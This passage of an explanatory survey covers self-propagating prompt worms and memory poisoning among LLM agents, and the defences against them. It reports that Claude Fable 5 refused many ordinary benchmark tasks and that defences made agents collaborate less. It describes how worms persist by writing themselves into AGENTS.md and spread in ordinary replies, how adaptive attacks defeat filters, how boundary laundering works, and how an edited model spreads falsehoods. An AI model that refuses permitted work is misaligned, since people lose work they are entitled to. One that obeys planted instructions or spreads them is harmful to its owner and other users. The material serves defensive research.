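*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack on agents that work as a team. One agent reads documents, another queries a database and a third writes code. A hostile document reaches only the first agent, which may have no access to anything valuable. Lee and Tiwari therefore wrote a prompt that each agent passes to the next, with a task for each role and a space for collected data. The database agent copies private records into that space, and the coding agent sends them to the attacker.

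They compared this prompt with one that didn't copy itself, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the conversation, the prompt without copying struggled to get past two agents, so it was of little use for stealing data, which required at least three. When all agents saw the full conversation, copying mattered less. For data theft by larger teams, the prompt without copying did 8.48% better on average, probably because the agents didn't have to reproduce a long text as well as do their part of the theft.

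The attacks failed more often against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, but largely because GPT-3.5 was less capable. When attacks with self-copying prompts failed, GPT-4o had ignored the instructions in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. (The paper describes these figures as shares of all attacks, but they come from its breakdown of failures.) GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made an error, which offers little protection against an attacker who can wait for a better model.

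### AgentWorm in four stages

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that infects unmodified OpenClaw agents in four stages. They are a different group from the Zhangs who studied Moltbook and LeechHijack.

The worm can only infect an agent that reads messages from strangers and is willing to take setup advice from them. An infected agent recommends a web page or a skill from OpenClaw's public store to the target, or sends it the instructions directly. If the target hesitates, the infected agent answers its doubts, for up to eight turns in each of three attempts. The second and third attempts raised the overall success rate from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 22% to 40% with Kimi K2.5.

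The worm can persist only if the target agent has permission to edit AGENTS.md, its file of operating instructions. The agent saves the worm there twice, once among the steps for starting a session and once as a rule for group conversations. OpenClaw's current scheme reserves edits to this file for humans, which would stop the worm at this step if the agent's file tools enforced that rule.

*Action.* The agent needs tools that can do what the attacker wants. At the next start, the software loads AGENTS.md and the agent carries out the new steps as its own routine. Zhang and colleagues tested three actions: collecting information about the machine, wasting computing power, and fetching further instructions from the attacker's web page. Wasting computing power harms the owner without benefiting anyone. Fetching instructions suits a parasite best, because the attacker can keep benefiting while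 the agent runs and can change the instructions at any time, as Taglicht did with Ash's constitution.

Transmission requires the agent to send messages that other agents will read. The rule for group conversations makes it add the worm's message to ordinary replies, such as a welcome to a new member.

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of three routes, three actions and five models, 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded if the worm's text was in AGENTS.md, the action ran after a restart, and the agent then included the worm in its answer to a routine message. The table gives the success rates.

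| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The skill route did best overall, but the researchers had installed the skills in advance, so the 82% doesn't seem to account for the chance that an agent would decline to install one.

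Zhang and colleagues' figures show that success depends on the action, although they conclude that it doesn't. Collecting information succeeded in 69% of trials and fetching orders in 57%, a gap too large to be chance with 750 trials each. With GLM-5 and a direct message, the rates were 62% and 16%. At least some models apparently screen a stranger's instructions by what the instructions would make them do.

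Once the worm was in AGENTS.md, no agent removed it, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Kimi K2.5 saved the worm in 65% of the main trials, ran its action in 48% and passed it on in 55%, so some agents spread the worm without running its action. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner who watched only for suspicious commands would miss them.

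The researchers also followed 30 chains of up to five hops for each route, apparently with MiniMax, the model that obeyed most often. The chains averaged 4.8 hops by skill, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. A link or skill name leads every agent to the same text, whereas in direct messages each agent writes the instructions out again. They become vaguer along the way, so a coordinator's directive might arrive as a suggestion from a peer.

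Later copies seem to have worked less well than early ones. Direct messages succeeded on 74% of hops. If that rate had stayed constant along the chain, about a fifth of the chains would have completed all five hops. But if the 74% is a share of all attempted hops, the average chain length of 3.0 implies that almost none did.

The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax, but only after the researchers rewrote it. Hermes's scanner blocked the original skills every time. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports a worm that crossed between different agent frameworks for three hops without such rewriting. Zha and Wang used an automated search for wording that would survive agents' summaries and paraphrases. They are withholding the frameworks' names and describing the agents' obedience only as "high" or "lower" while the developers work on fixes, so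 their result is hard to compare with AgentWorm's.

### Waiting for a contact

An instruction held only in a session's context has to reach another agent before the session ends. Cohen and colleagues also built a worm of this kind, hidden in an image, that made the assistant forward it immediately. A stored instruction can spread at any later contact, such as the next email or the arrival of a new group member. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the change from an attack that a reset clears to one that can spread without the attacker's continued access.

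Stored text can affect the model only if it reaches the model again. Zha and Wang describe three steps that must happen in order: the agent writes hostile text to a file, the software later shows that file to the model, and the model then takes a high-risk action. Months may pass between the first two steps.

Files that load on a schedule, such as a heartbeat checklist, make the second step almost certain. Zha and Wang found 31 files or other stores in three frameworks that could carry a worm. The model received the contents of 26 of them as if the user had typed them, and agents obeyed this text more often than text in the system prompt. A scheduled check can also start a turn in which the agent posts to a shared channel, so a worm in the scheduled file can spread without anyone messaging the agent first.

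In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, an infectious prompt died out when agents didn't retrieve it from memory. The GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, and before speaking, each recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A model rated the infectious prompt's importance at 1.94 out of 10, so other memories outranked it and it stopped spreading after about three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a line that manipulated the rating, the score rose to 10 and the prompt reached every agent, in 4.7 turns for a town of 10 and about 11 for a town of 50.

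(They describe the spread as more efficient in larger towns because it took fewer turns relative to the number of agents. But that is what to expect from any infection that can double each turn. Five times as many agents need only between two and three more doublings.)

In some cases, agents are connected through storage they share. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which instructions spread between coding assistants through git repositories, the shared project folders where programmers keep their code. An infected assistant only has to leave the instructions in the project, and other assistants find them when they start work.

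### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infection causes, to judge whether an outbreak will grow. For a self-propagating prompt it is

$$R = c \times a \times f$$

where $c$ is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts before it stops being infectious, $a$ is the chance that a contacted agent adopts the instruction, and $f$ is the chance that an agent which has adopted it passes it on intact. This is the formula $R = bT$ for biological parasites in more detail, since the number of contacts depends on how long the infection lasts.

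Take an invented worm that sits in agents' memory files. Each infected agent meets 20 others before its owner finds the text, one in ten of them adopts it, and 80% of those pass it on in working form, so

$$R = 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 1.6$$

Ten infected agents infect 16 more, who infect about 26, and the fifth round adds about 105. If the owners found the text in half the time, each agent would meet only ten others and $R$ would be 0.8. Ten infected agents would then infect eight more, who would infect about six, and the outbreak would end after about 50 infections, including the first ten. A version that lasted for a single session and reached two agents would have an $R$ of 0.16, and it could grow only if more than half of the agents it reached adopted it and passed it on.

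Zhang and colleagues estimate $R$ for AgentWorm by multiplying the success rate by an assumed five contacts per round of interaction, which gives 4.2 for MiniMax and 2.0 for Kimi. The success rate is somewhat too strict for this purpose because it also requires the action to run, and the worm can spread without that. MiniMax passed the worm on in 95% of trials and Kimi in 55%, which would raise the estimates to about 4.8 and 2.8.

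At these rates, an outbreak among Kimi agents would grow even if each infected agent met just two others, instead of the assumed five, before somebody cleaned it. The more doubtful assumption is that agents elsewhere would adopt the worm as readily as those in the laboratory did.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 40,000 agents. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, the infection settled at about 95% or more of the population. If they cleaned half, it settled at 37–58%, depending on the model, but died out when each agent had only one contact per round.

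$R$ is an average, so it hides large differences between agents. Suppose that one agent in a hundred posts to a forum with 1,000 readers and the others contact nobody. The average is ten contacts, but a worm that starts in a randomly chosen agent will usually reach no other agent. The simple formula also treats every contact as new, although agents in the same few channels meet each other repeatedly. It leaves out the time between infections, which determines whether people can respond before the worm has spread widely. It also assumes that the tenth copy works as well as the first, which wasn't true of AgentWorm's direct messages. Finally, $R$ doesn't measure harm, since a worm that only copies itself can have a high $R$.

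### False beliefs without commands

A false statement can also spread between agents without any instruction to repeat it. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical platform that gives every agent a harmless prompt that nobody can change. The attacker adds an agent whose model has been altered beforehand.

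The alteration starts with further training that makes the model more inclined to support its claims with evidence, including evidence it makes up. A targeted edit to some of its weights then replaces a fact with a falsehood. In conversation, the agent gives the falsehood as its honest answer and argues for it. The agent still does about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so an ordinary check of its abilities wouldn't expose the alteration.

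Ju and colleagues put such agents in a chatroom with unaltered ones, using the open models Vicuna, Llama 3 and Gemma. The false claims spread increasingly to the unaltered agents as the conversation went on. Claims meant to provoke conflict spread slightly less well. Some agents stored the chat and consulted it later, and the false claims still influenced them after the altered agent had gone.

A filter that looks for commands would not catch a false belief. A false belief also survives rewording better than AgentWorm's direct messages do, because an agent can pass on the claim in its own words. If several agents repeat the claim, they may appear to have confirmed it independently.

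However, every agent in the chatroom could read every message, so the altered agent could persuade all the others directly. The design doesn't show how far a claim would travel through agents that had no contact with the source. The three models are also old and small by the standards of 2026. Ju and colleagues recommend fact-checking tools as a defence, and agents that routinely look things up may already be harder to mislead about public facts. Searching would help less with a claim about a colleague's new address or a company's refund policy.

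### From the laboratory to open platforms

Real platforms mix agents that run on different models. With five contacts and MiniMax's rates, AgentWorm's $R$ is about 4.8, but it would fall to just under 1 if four in five agents ran on a model that always refused. AgentWorm's tests included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is unknown whether any model is that resistant. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most MemPoison attacks on Hermes Agent. But an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, copied Morris II almost every time, more reliably than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a developer's reputation for safety is not enough to predict whether its models will resist.

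Owners could stop the worm by requiring their approval for every change to an agent's instructions. Zhang and colleagues checked for such caution in OpenClaw settings files that people had published on GitHub. None of the 36 backups and 14 active deployments restricted the commands an agent could run or isolated its tools from the rest of the machine. Owners who publish their settings may be less careful than others, but approval is also tiresome. One user who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on it went back to an older version.

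Approving commands would not have stopped the worm from spreading. When Zhang and colleagues restricted commands, the harmful actions stopped, but agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because they edit files with a separate tool, which the restriction did not cover. Isolation stopped the worm completely, since changes to AGENTS.md no longer reached the real file.

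Worms that copy themselves exactly are easier for moderators to stop. Moltbook's ban on duplicate posts would catch many of them, and a worm that lets agents reword it risks becoming less effective. A worm that spreads through a link or a skill avoids both problems, but it depends on a single page or package. Removing that page or package would stop new infections by the same route, though agents already infected would keep the instructions in their files.

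Zhang and colleagues' test channels also had no human members and little other traffic. In a busy channel, the worm's message would compete with many others, and someone might ask why an agent was telling newcomers to edit their configuration. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

These experiments all took place in controlled settings. Cohen and colleagues avoided existing products to avoid releasing a worm, and Zhang and colleagues present their work as a way to identify such threats "before they materialize in the wild". The nearest parallel on Moltbook is the bait that Zenity Labs posted and other accounts then varied. Nobody counted how many further copies each variation led to, so we can't tell whether the bait's reproduction number was near 1.

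## Defences that act on messages

A defence can first stop a hostile message when the agent receives it. In an invented example, agent A works for a small shop and can use its email, calendar and customer list. Its owner has asked it to arrange a delivery with agent B, which works for a supplier. B has been reading a poisoned web page. B's next message proposes Tuesday at ten, then asks A to email the customer list to an outside address "to confirm the account". A can't just discard the message, because it also contains the proposed delivery time, which the owner wanted.

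### Labels

The defence with the least overhead labels each message with its sender. In Lee and Tiwari's version, LLM tagging, software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving model doesn't treat it as coming from its user. This adds a few tokens. Lee and Tiwari tested tagging against their self-copying prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and by itself it cut the attack's success rate by only 5%. This is not surprising, because the receiving model already has information about which agent it is talking to, and the name doesn't indicate which of that agent's requests to refuse.

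Tagging worked much better when combined with other defences. With an instruction never to modify the user's instructions, it let 3% of attacks through. With the sandwich defence, in which the software repeats the user's request around the other agent's message, it let 16% through. It let none through with marking, which inserts a special symbol into the text to separate user prompts from agent prompts. A label and a rule probably work better together because the rule gives the model a way to use the label.

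The result for marking needs some caution, however, because marking alone also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari rewrote their prompt to disrupt the symbols. After that, 76% of attacks succeeded. They don't report a similar attempt against the combination, and they acknowledge that automated searches can find prompts that get past defences like tagging.

Evaluations from 2026 are less encouraging. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences, including spotlighting, the method from which Lee and Tiwari took their marking. They count it among the less effective ones. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a test of a sandwich-style reminder not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. The reminder made agents much less likely to save hostile instructions from images and PDFs, and somewhat less likely to save them from plain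 text. Once an instruction was in memory, a reminder to ask before acting on stored rules made almost no difference. (Checks on stored content are a separate defence.)

A label also identifies only the last sender. Agent A sees agent B's name on the message, although the request came from whoever wrote the web page. Signatures like those on OpenAI's message board wouldn't help either, because B did send the message.

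### Training and filters

Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions that arrive in outside content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works when a main agent delegates to specialised ones. Its benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, has 949 pairings of 97 ordinary office, banking, chat and travel tasks with hostile instructions hidden in tool results. The attacks don't adapt to the model. The table gives the results for agents with no defence beyond the model's own training.

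| Model | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

The two strongest models are far more resistant than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite's low attack success rate is weaker evidence of resistance, because a model that fails at most ordinary tasks will probably fail at the attacker's too. Lee and Tiwari saw the same with GPT-3.5.

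The result for Claude Fable 5 may be partly due to refusals. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present. It also completed 69.1% of the tasks, so the 52 refusals probably come from more than one version of the test. They suspect that the model became cautious because it associated the benchmark with security testing. If so, it might refuse less in ordinary work and also resist attacks less.

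Even a rate of zero leaves room for a patient attacker. With no successes in 949 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, someone who sent 250 independent messages would have a chance of

$$1-(1-0.004)^{250}\approx 63\%$$

of getting at least one through. Wording matters even more than persistence. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack here, but Pulipaka and colleagues' optimised wording got it to store nearly every false memory about behaviour. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn against reading the zero as general robustness, and point to a large red-teaming competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model they tried.

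A filter is a second check, outside the agent's model, that screens what the agent is about to read and removes or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Attackers who adapt to a published filter often defeat it. Ma and colleagues showed this with an attacker that knew nothing about the defence and learned only how often each wording succeeded. In each of six rounds, a language model studied the wordings tried so far, guessed at the defence and wrote a new wording.

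The filter PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but after the six rounds 28.0% of attacks got through. The attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% with the filter DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% with ProtectAI. These filters still helped, since the same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against an agent with no defence. Ma and colleagues cite work in which stronger attackers, with access to the models' weights and full knowledge of the defences, pushed the success rate back above 90% against many published defences.

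PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that agents needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. A filter that deleted B's whole message would protect the customer list but lose the delivery time.

Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, where an injection can be one more item on the list. On these tasks, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Conversations between agents are often like this, since an owner who says "arrange it with the supplier" expects A to act on much of what B asks.

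### The security tax

An agent can also become too wary. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated agents working towards a shared goal while an attacker controlled one of them and used it to corrupt the rest. They tried general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a hostile instruction safely. (This is the technique of memory poisoning, turned to the owner's advantage.)

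The defences reduced both the spread of hostile instructions and the agents' obedience to them, but they also tended to make the agents collaborate less, which is the "tax" in the title. This happens because a hostile request can look like a colleague's unusual but legitimate one, so an agent that has become suspicious of hostile requests will also refuse some legitimate ones.

Newer models may lose less cooperation. GPT-5.5, which came out after these experiments, completed most of its tasks on MultiAgentDojo and resisted every attack there, but that benchmark doesn't measure cooperation separately.

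### Limits on what the agent may do

Defenders argue that limits on permissions hold even when a filter misses an attack. If A's email tool can write only to addresses on the owner's list, the software blocks an email to any other address, however B words the request and even if A agrees to it.

Irregular proposes that every skill or other add-on declare in advance what access it needs. A weather skill, for instance, would declare that it needs to reach one weather service and does not need to write files. If a forum post then persuaded the agent to do something else with the skill, the platform would block the action and log it. Irregular also proposes passwords that expire quickly and owner approval for sensitive operations. It favours signed tools, but points out that a signature protects only against a malicious tool. An agent can still misuse genuine tools on a stranger's instructions.

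Ma and colleagues' tests largely support the defenders. Progent, a system that restricts which tool calls an agent may make, let 7.7% of adaptive attacks through on GPT-4o-mini, and rewording made attacks little or no more successful than the fixed attack. It reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE, which allows a sensitive detail such as a payment recipient only if it can be traced to the user, performed similarly, though Ma and some of the same colleagues developed it. A third system, DRIFT, relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks raised its failure rate from 2.6% to 6.4%, which suggests that a limit enforced by a model shares some of a filter's weakness.

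None of these three systems had the filters' trouble with open-ended requests. For many such requests, Progent and DRIFT gave the agent only tools for reading, so it had no tools to carry out an injected command. But it presumably couldn't carry out the to-do list either.

A limit covers only the actions that someone thought to restrict. For example, restricting commands didn't stop AgentWorm from spreading. A limit also can't stop an attacker who needs only permitted actions. If the supplier's address is on the owner's list of permitted addresses and the attacker can read the supplier's mail, A may send the customer list to that address.

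### A plan made before reading

CaMeL keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea Simon Willison published two years earlier.

CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models. The planner reads only the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The reader handles untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks rules before each tool call.

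Suppose the shop's owner asks A to put the delivery time from B's message in the calendar. The planner writes a program with three steps: fetch the message, have the reader extract a date and time, and create a calendar entry. The reader receives the request for the customer list along with the rest of the message, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step for sending email. Because the planner never receives the message, nothing B writes in it can add a step.

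B can still influence the data, for example by giving a false time, which the program will put in the calendar. If the owner had asked A to send the invoice to the address in B's message, B could supply the attacker's address. The interpreter's rules are meant for such cases. A rule could forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it, and the interpreter could enforce this because it tracks which values are private and which came from B. If the program has separate branches for accepting and declining a time, B can also influence which branch A takes.

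In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences. Rewording an attack doesn't help against it if the rules are right, since it never tries to recognise attacks. It also cost the most in completed tasks on four of the five models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues put CaMeL into every agent on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 with the two strongest models. (One of the group, Shumailov, is also one of CaMeL's developers.)

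Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can take another step when it finds an unexpected gap in its data, but a CaMeL agent can do only what its plan provides for. In some tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The plan didn't check for this, so the program continued with the wrong data.

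### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can disappear when that agent passes its results to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a main agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider as well.

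The first two agents handled the database's contents as data, and their programs didn't change. The main agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the request as its user's instruction. Its planner therefore read the whole text, including the hostile part, and added a step that emailed the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

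They also prove that in any hierarchy of this kind, if agents can pass one tool's output to another and at least one tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text change an agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the second agent's planner reads, and a set of values, which the planner can refer to by name but not see. The interpreter refuses to run a request if its instruction depends on anything a tool has returned. The main agent can therefore tell the notification agent to "send the provided content" and pass the summary as one of the values.

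On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% was about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all through boundary laundering. This rate probably understates the danger of boundary laundering, since the benchmark's attacks weren't written to exploit it. On the maintenance benchmark, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points with the two strongest models.

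The tests used no rules about where data may go, so they cover hijacked plans but not misused data. The interpreter also has a known gap that lets it treat a value as trusted even when untrusted text determined that value indirectly, by deciding whether the program ran a particular step. The current software therefore does not fully provide the guarantee that the design does.

Conversation between equals is harder to fit into this scheme than a fixed task. The planner can foresee every step when the owner asks for one calendar entry, but if the owner asks A to work out a delivery with B, the right next step depends on what B says. B might propose another day, ask for a loading bay or want to split the order, and the planner would need a branch for each possibility before reading any of B's messages. If the planner instead reads B's replies and revises the plan, it also reads B's request for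 the customer list.

In a hierarchy, each agent takes instructions from the one above and the first takes them from the user, so it is clear whose instructions to trust. A and B have different owners, and neither is in charge. They may also exchange many messages or leave notes in a shared store, so software cannot separate instructions from data at a single point. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

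A self-propagating prompt could still spread through CaMeL agents on a public forum. If an owner told a CaMeL agent to read new posts and comment on them, no post could make it open a file or send an email. But the agent's reader model would write the comments after seeing the posts, so it could copy the prompt into a comment that the next agent would read. The CaMeL agent would then be much like AgentWorm's "asymptomatic carriers". A rule against publishing anything derived from untrusted text would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from replying to anyone.

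### Watching the whole network

The defences so far protect A by examining or restricting A. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, look for the attacker in the pattern of messages among many agents. (They are a different group from the one that built MemPoison.)

After each round of conversation, G-Safeguard draws a graph in which agents are points and messages are the links between them. It turns each agent's statements, and the messages on each link, into embeddings. A graph neural network, a model that learns from points together with their neighbours, then updates the numbers $h_i$ that describe agent $i$ over several layers $l$:

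$$h_i^{(l)}=\text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\;\text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)},e_{ij})\big\}\Big)$$

Here $j$ runs over the agents that write to $i$, $e_{ij}$ describes the messages between them, and $\psi$ combines the two. AGGR pools the results for all these agents, and COMB merges them with the network's existing representation of $i$. The last layer gives the probability that $i$ is an attacker. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents, so they can still receive messages but can't send any.

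Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations in which they knew who the attackers were. They define the attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or give wrong answers. The table shows this rate for GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain.

| Attack | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about common-sense questions | 29.06% | 45.93% | 27.50% |
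| Malicious tool output | 3.07% | 36.54% | 2.96% |
| False records in an agent's memory | 8.78% | 18.13% | 9.95% |

G-Safeguard mostly kept the problem at its starting level. On average, it lowered the rate by about 22 percentage points for misinformation, 13 for tool attacks and 16 for memory attacks. A version trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups without retraining. It reduced the rate after three rounds from 50.77% to 11.54% with 65 agents, and from 22.81% to 2.19% with 80 agents.

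For agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts (29.16% against 20.83% in a chain, for example). Cutting links may have stopped some agents from correcting others. The attackers' task was to spread misinformation, not to avoid detection, so the results don't show how well G-Safeguard would work against an attacker who had studied it.

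Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard acts only after an attack has begun, when some agents have already adopted the false information. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that these infected agents keep spreading the false information after the attacker has been cut off. Their system therefore looks for attackers and infected agents separately. It replaces each attacker with a copy of a trusted agent and uses a language model to remove the harmful content from infected agents' replies.

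In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the rate for memory attacks was 38.3% without a defence, 18.0% with G-Safeguard and 6.1% with INFA-Guard. For tool attacks, the rates were 67.5%, 13.1% and 2.1%. Replacing an agent does little harm when all the agents are debating the same question. It would do more harm if the replaced agent were the only one with access to the database. The replacement is a copy of a trusted agent and has that agent's role and tools, so the team would lose its database access.

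Network layout affects how far an attack spreads, but it may be impossible to choose a safe layout in advance. The LessWrong post *architecture matters for multi agent security* reports tests of several layouts with six models. The safest layout in one environment was the riskiest in another. The tests used harmful requests from users, not injected messages.

Detection across a network also requires someone who can see all the messages and cut the links. A company can do this for its own team of agents, and a forum's operator could do it for its members. But the shop and the supplier each see only their own side, and a conversation between two agents gives a detector little to compare. If the shop's software flagged B and cut it off, the customer list would be safe, but A would still have no delivery time.

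## Defences that act on memory

If hostile text gets past the defences that act on messages, the owner has more chances to stop the attack. Software can check a record before storing it, protect it in the store and check it again when a search returns it. Once somebody notices the harm, the owner can look for the hostile record and try to undo its effects.

In the earlier example of the hospital agent with a shared memory, an attacker might try to make the agent record that patient 17's data are now under patient 42's number.

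### Before the agent stores a record

Sunil and colleagues tested MINJA against a health-record agent and also added a guard to such an agent. The guard searches each request for phrases typical of the attack, such as "Knowledge:" or "refer", and can send doubtful cases to a language model. If the request passes, the agent answers it, and the guard gives the exchange a trust score between 0 and 1. Dangerous code or an irrelevant or wrong answer lowers the score. The software stores only exchanges that score high enough.

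The experiment ran the attack with 101 poisoned requests on two models, each serving as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 exchanges reached the memory check, which scored them all at 0.4 or below and rejected them. Only two came from poisoned requests, so most of the rejected exchanges were presumably harmless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the check stored 82 of 151 exchanges, and 54 of those stored contained the attacker's instruction.

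Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, because a strict one blocks useful memories and a loose one admits poisoned ones. Suppose three honest records score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two poisoned ones score 0.6 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.65 blocks an honest record, a threshold of 0.4 admits a poisoned one, and no threshold sorts all five correctly.

The two runs don't demonstrate this trade-off, however, because they used different models with the same threshold. With Gemini, all 82 stored exchanges, poisoned and harmless, had a trust score of exactly 1.0, so no threshold could have separated them. All 54 poisoned exchanges contained "Knowledge:", one of the phrases the guard was supposed to look for, and Sunil and colleagues don't explain why it let them through. The guard could also compare the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, but a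 working hospital wouldn't have those correct answers.

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built against their false emails, also considers where a memory came from. It has three policies for saving memories. The most lenient asks a language model only whether the information will be useful. The middle one asks for four scores between 0 and 1: how identifiable the source is ($o$), how reliable the information is ($r$), how useful it will be ($u$), and what type it is ($t$). The type is 0 for a fact, 0.1 for a contact detail, 0.7 for a workflow and 1 for an instruction. The software then computes usefulness and risk:

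$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

It stores the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

These formulas let through the attack that Torres and colleagues use as their example, an email with a false new address for a coworker. An untrusted email has an $o$ of 0.2 and a contact detail has a $t$ of 0.1, so the risk is only 0.08. Even if the model scores the email's reliability at zero, an address that seems essential gets a usefulness score of 0.6. A plain fact has a risk of zero whoever sends it. These scores probably help explain why the middle policy still admitted 70–84% of the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

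The strictest policy scores each memory on seven criteria, including whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. It rejects a memory outright if the memory could change the agent's behaviour harmfully. Because the scoring model has to read the hostile text, a second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini. It admitted 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the long checklist.

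### While the record is in the store

Someone who gains access to the memory store can also change a record after the agent has written it. Torra and Bras-Amorós argue that standard cryptography already solves this part of the problem.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the slightest change to the text produces a different fingerprint. To protect a whole history, the software can chain the fingerprints together:

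$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}\,\|\,m_n)$$

Here $m_n$ is the newest record, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two texts. If someone alters an old record, its fingerprint and all later ones stop matching. Torra and Bras-Amorós also propose signing records, which shows who wrote them, and encrypting the store, so that an attacker can't read it and tailor records to its contents.

These measures would stop some of the known attacks. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store, but software that accepts only signed records would reject the planted ones. In the MemoryTrap demonstration, where a package's script reportedly changed Claude Code's memory file, a stored fingerprint would have revealed the change. But the fingerprint and the signing key would have to be kept where the script couldn't reach them, or it could update them.

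Neither measure helps against MINJA or a hostile web page, because in those attacks the agent writes the false record itself. If the hospital's agent signs everything it stores, the record about patient 17 will have a valid signature. The signature proves that the agent wrote the record but, as on OpenAI's message board, doesn't prove that the content is true. In an example from Torra and Bras-Amorós, agent B adds the statement that Hypatia was a woman to a shared knowledge base and signs it. B could also sign the statement that Hypatia was a car, and the signature would be equally valid. Torra and Bras-Amorós acknowledge that malicious interactions are the hardest case and leave them to future research.

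They did implement one measure, private information retrieval, which lets an agent consult an outside knowledge base without revealing which entry it wants. It needs two copies of the knowledge base on servers that don't share information. The agent sends one server a random selection $S$ of entry numbers. It sends the other the same selection, except that it adds the wanted entry $i$, or removes it if it was already there. Each server combines its selected entries with XOR, an operation in which two identical entries cancel out. When the agent combines the two replies, everything cancels except the entry it wanted:

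$$\Big(\bigoplus_{j\in S}x_j\Big)\oplus\Big(\bigoplus_{j\in S\,\triangle\,\{i\}}x_j\Big)=x_i$$

A malicious server can't prepare a false answer to a particular question, because the question is hidden from it. But if both copies of the memory already contain a false entry, the agent will retrieve it intact. Torra and Bras-Amorós built this defence for a small program that reasons with logical rules, and they don't report testing it against an attack on a language-model agent.

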